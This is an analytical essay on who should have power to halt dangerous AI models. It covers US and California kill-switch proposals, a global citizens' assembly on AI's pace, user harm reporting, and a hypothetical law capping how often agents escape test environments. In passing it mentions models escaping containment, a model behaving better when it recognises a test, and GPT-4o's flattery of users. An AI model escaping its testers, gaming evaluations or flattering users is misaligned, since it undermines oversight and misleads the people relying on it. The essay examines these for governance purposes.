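Most of the recent American proposals would give a public body the power to stop a dangerous model. A bipartisan July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards (ARI (2026)).

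The most prominent House proposal is the SAFE AI Act. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released its outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties. The Act would also let the government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text.

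*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) relies more on prevention. Within six months, federal scientific, defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards with safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and copy the way the government classifies nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside the companies and check safeguards while developers were building a model. The framework compares them to the Pentagon staff who inspect weapons in contractors' factories. It would also make companies liable if they knowingly hid serious risks in military AI.

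These examiners would have full access to facilities and models and could catch problems early. But working inside a company for years would put them at risk of capture by that company. The framework also leaves the hazard levels entirely to agencies, although how much protection each level deserves is partly a value judgment.

California is further ahead. Governor Newsom ordered a review in September and published an expert panel's recommendations on 18 November (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Under the recommendations, the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could also cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work on legislation from January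 (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). On 7 December, legislators introduced bills that include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and compulsory emergency shutdown plans (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

The California process is one workable combination, in which experts recommend and elected legislators decide. It can also move fairly quickly, since less than three months passed between the governor's order and the first bills. Most American frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so the state has more influence over them than a state normally would. Congress could remove that influence. A draft Senate bill from September would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington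 block unsafe models*).

| Proposal | Who would set the standards | Who could stop a dangerous model | Effect on state laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Congress and the federal government | The federal government | States could go further |
| Senate draft | Congress, through a legal duty of care | The federal government | Overridden |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies | No emergency power proposed | Not mentioned |
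| California's recommendations | The state | The state | Newsom wants Congress to adopt them or treat them as a minimum |

A power to shut down models needs a clear rule for when to use it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the published summaries of the California and House proposals do not specify what evidence would count as an "emergency" or a "serious and immediate danger". Whoever held the power would have to decide that under pressure, while dealing with the company's lawyers. A vague trigger also makes political misuse easier, because a president could call a model dangerous to punish its developer for criticising him. This worry is more than theoretical, given Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department.

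ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* offers two protections against misuse. A court would promptly review any emergency action, and the whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The expiry date forces legislators to reconsider the scheme, but developers could also use it to get rid of their regulator by persuading a deadlocked Congress not to renew it.

### A global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

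In all these American plans, public authority comes from elected officials and the agencies they create, which can bind only companies within their jurisdiction. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang want citizens from around the world to decide how fast frontier AI should advance. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), published eleven days after Amodei called for a slower pace, they propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of developers and national governments.

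Agreement among chief executives does not stop the AI race, because each company fears its competitors and the US and Chinese governments fear each other. American companies and officials use the threat from China as their main argument against binding rules at home, so ending the international race would remove the best excuse for the race among American companies.

Landemore and Tang think the race to develop AI is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, as many people describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In a stag hunt, which takes its name from a story by Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. A hare is a much smaller meal, so a hunter leaves only if he expects the others to leave. In AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the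 technology safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that one developer or country gets by racing alone.

Some invented numbers show how this works. The table gives one developer's payoff, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

If the developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q*, it expects 4*q* from slowing down and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, from racing. Slowing down is better when 4*q* is greater than 2 + *q*, which requires *q* to be above two thirds. So a developer that would much prefer a shared slowdown will still race if it thinks its rival has only an even chance of joining in.

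Trust becomes harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose there are six, and a single one that races spoils the slowdown for the rest. If each is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all five of a developer's rivals do so is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which is too low for that developer to slow down. At 95% each, the chance is 77%, which is high enough. A small increase in confidence can therefore change what every developer does, without anyone forcing them.

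This is why Landemore and Tang want assurance instead of a world government. They argue that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who would help with verification. But when a company engages the evaluators and defines the risk thresholds they apply, those evaluators can't reassure its competitors, let alone a rival government.

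The argument depends on the payoffs. If a developer valued racing alone at 5 instead of 3, racing would give it 2 + 3*q*, which is always more than 4*q*, so it would race however much it trusted its rival. An executive who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, or a president who wants to lead above all, may well see the game that way. Verification might help even then. If a rival discovered the cheating within a month and started racing again, the cheat's lead would be brief and perhaps worth only 2.5, which would make the game a stag hunt. So good verification could achieve much of what Landemore and Tang want, even if they are too optimistic about the players' motives.

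It is less obvious that the trusted witness should be a citizens' assembly. Randomly chosen people cannot inspect a data centre, so they would depend on technical evaluators. Governments have also managed without an assembly before, as when they negotiated the limits under which International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. An assembly would add a credible answer to a question of values, which is how fast is too fast. Governments might disagree about that even if they agreed on how fast AI is improving, and a limit chosen by people with no financial or military stake in AI may look fairer than one proposed by whoever is ahead.

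The one real precedent for an assembly on this scale is the Global Assembly of 2021, which brought together 100 people, chosen by lot from around the world, to discuss climate change. They met online for 68 hours, with interpreters, and presented their first conclusions at that year's UN climate conference, whose delegates were not bound by them. The project showed that a global assembly can reach conclusions in a few months, but not that governments will take them into account.

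A hundred-member assembly that mirrored the world's population would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. The US government is unlikely to let such a body decide how fast its most valuable industry develops. The Chinese government might press its citizens to vote as instructed, and members from any authoritarian country could have good reason to fear speaking freely. Secret ballots would protect members when they vote, but not during discussion. Nobody could compel a government to accept the result, so any major power could ignore it. The proposal makes more sense as a way to suggest a limit to governments that already want to slow down and need a fair one to agree on.

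### How much power a public process has

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2025), by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, provides a scale, the Democracy Levels, that describes how far an organisation has handed its decisions to a democratic process. At level 0, the organisation decides alone. Just above that, the public informs decisions that the organisation still makes. Higher up, the process produces decisions that the organisation has committed to carry out. Near the top, the organisation no longer controls which questions come up or how people answer them.

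The scale makes it harder to describe a survey as "democratising AI". The companies' experiments with public input belong near the bottom of it, however well run.

A high level of public power isn't right for every decision. An assembly should have more power over how often safeguards may fail than over whether a particular safeguard works, so a single institution could reasonably give the public different levels of power over different parts of its work.

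A company that wants to give outsiders authority over its decisions has to bind itself, which is difficult when it can change its own rules. Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt. Its members are experts rather than randomly chosen citizens, and Meta has promised to obey its rulings on whether to restore or remove particular posts. But Meta still decides its general policies. In January 2025 it announced an end to its American fact-checking programme, and the board later criticised Meta for making the changes hastily. A legislature can bind a company to a public decision much more reliably than the company can bind itself, because the company can't repeal the law.

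A Citizens' Track on AI would apply a similar idea to diplomacy by giving assemblies of ordinary people a regular place in international talks. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other interested groups, but no body of randomly chosen citizens. With a citizens' track, delegates would hear the citizens' recommendations alongside the scientists' findings. Governments would still make the decisions, so the citizens would have little power, and talks held about once a year would be far too slow to govern any single model. The track would be most useful for questions that stay open for years, such as whether to permit AI that designs its successors. The main danger is that ministers would welcome the citizens publicly without changing their policies.

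### Reports from users after release

A reporting system could involve everyone who uses a model, whereas assemblies involve a few hundred people at most, and it would catch problems that neither experts nor assemblies had foreseen. Medicine has relied on such systems for decades. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme for reporting the side effects of drugs in 1964, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, and patients have been able to report directly since 2005.

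On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company's tests had looked good, although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Within days users complained about the problem the tests had missed, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, sooner than any citizens' assembly could have responded. But OpenAI also concluded that training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the problem worse. People enjoy flattery, so their instant ratings were a worse guide to what was good for them than their considered complaints.

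In this case the developer received the complaints and decided what to do about them. A public reporting system would send them to an agency, which could look for patterns across companies and order an investigation. Jessica Dai and colleagues have studied how to find such patterns when nobody knows what share of harmed people report. Suppose that teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users but send 30% of the reports of harm, nearly four times as many per person as other users. The chatbot may harm teenagers more often, teenagers may be more likely to report harm, or both. Dai and colleagues identify the assumptions about reporting habits needed to rule out the possibility that differences in reporting explain the whole gap. They tested their method on data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, and it found groups known to be at higher risk using a fraction of the data that researchers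 had originally needed.

User reports are a good way to find common harms but almost useless against a single catastrophe, because they come only after harm has happened. They also come only from people who notice the harm and want to complain. Someone who gets a model's help with a weapon won't report it, and a pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam may never learn that AI was involved. Companies or campaigners could also flood the system with false reports, which AI makes very easy to write.

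### A combined design at work

These designs have different weaknesses, so combining them could make up for some of those weaknesses. Suppose a legislature wants to limit how often AI agents break out of the systems in which developers test them. It asks an assembly of 100 randomly chosen citizens what the limit should be. After four months, the assembly recommends withdrawing any model that escapes in more than one in 1,000 standard test tasks. The legislature writes this into law and assigns an agency to enforce it. The next year, a developer finishes a new model.

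| When | Who acts | What happens | Who can overrule it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The year before | Assembly, then legislature | They set the limit at one escape per 1,000 tasks | The legislature can change or reject the recommendation |
| Day 0 | Independent testers | The model escapes in 9 of 3,000 tasks | A second team can repeat the test |
| Day 1 | Agency | It orders the developer to stop using the model, including inside the company | A court, which must hear an appeal within a week |
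| Days 2 to 60 | Developer | It repairs the model and asks for a new test, and the order ends if the model passes | The agency can reject a faulty test |
| Days 30 to 45 | A new panel of 30 citizens | It hears both sides and advises on whether this model deserves an exception | The legislature |
| Day 60 | Legislature | It votes on whether to lift the order | Voters, at the next election |

The testers found nine escapes in 3,000 tasks, three times the permitted number. They can be 95% confident that the true rate is between about 1.4 and 5.7 per 1,000, which is above the permitted 1 per 1,000, so the result is unlikely to be bad luck. The agency can act in a day because the citizens and the legislature have already decided what rate is dangerous enough to matter.

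The panel of citizens in the second month instead considers whether to make an exception. A hospital may already be relying on the model to plan operations, for example, or the halt may be costing far more than anyone expected. Whether such reasons justify an exception is mainly a question of values, and 30 people can consider it over two weekends while the model is switched off.

The law also needs to specify what happens if the legislature fails to vote by day 60. Letting the order lapse protects the public against officials who cling to emergency powers, but it also lets a developer's allies end the restrictions on the model just by preventing a vote, which is easy in a deadlocked Congress. The answer could depend on the basis for the order. An order that enforces a limit the legislature has already approved should stay in force until the model passes or the legislature lifts the order.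 An order the agency issued against a danger that no rule covers should lapse unless the legislature votes to keep it.

After release, user reports would show whether the tests had measured the right thing. If hundreds of people complained that an approved model had accessed their accounts without permission, the agency would order a new test, and a later assembly could reconsider the limit.

### Where the combined design could fail

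A captured agency or testing body could help an unsafe model pass without falsifying anything, by running fewer tests. Suppose that a model escapes in an average of 2 out of 1,000 tasks, which is double the limit. If the testers run 3,000 tasks, the chance of seeing no escapes is about 0.25%. If they run 300, the chance is about 55%, and if they see none, the company can truthfully announce that the model passed without a failure. The number of tests looks like a technical detail, but setting it too low would largely cancel the citizens' decision about the limit. The legislature should therefore fix the strength of the test along with the limit, and the testers should publish every count of tasks and escapes. Even an honest test may mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

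A political attack could be quicker, because the president could dismiss the agency's head on the first day and the new head could declare that the testers had used the wrong tasks. A court could enforce a clear statutory duty, but the model would be in use while the case proceeded.

Interested groups could manipulate the assembly when it sets the limit. They would have little chance of bribing its members beforehand, because nobody knows who will be chosen, but they could try to influence who writes the briefing papers and which experts appear. Members might also react very differently to hearing that a model "escapes once in every 1,000 tasks" and hearing that it "stays contained 99.9% of the time", although the two mean the same thing. An organiser could show both descriptions and let each side nominate witnesses. The 30-person panel is more vulnerable, since it meets when a company has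 a great deal of money at stake and everyone knows what is in dispute. Keeping its members' names secret until they have finished would make it harder to bribe or threaten them.

Foreign competition could make the halt damaging or pointless. The law could apply to any model used in the country, wherever its developer is based, which would at least treat domestic and foreign companies alike in that market. It could not stop a foreign developer from training a more dangerous model at home, and it would be very hard to stop people from running a downloaded model. If a rival country gained a serious advantage during the 60 days, legislators would face great pressure to raise the limit. The combined design is therefore much safer if the main AI powers adopt similar limits and can check each other's compliance, which is the problem Landemore and Tang set out to solve.

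The penalty for ignoring the order also has to exceed what the company would earn by disobeying. If the model earns $20 million a day, a 60-day halt costs the developer $1.2 billion, so a $1 million fine would do little to deter it. Customers would notice if a public product stayed online, but nobody outside the company could easily tell whether its engineers were still using the model internally to help build the next one. An agency would need examiners inside the company, or reliable records of what its computers were doing, to know whether the developer had obeyed.
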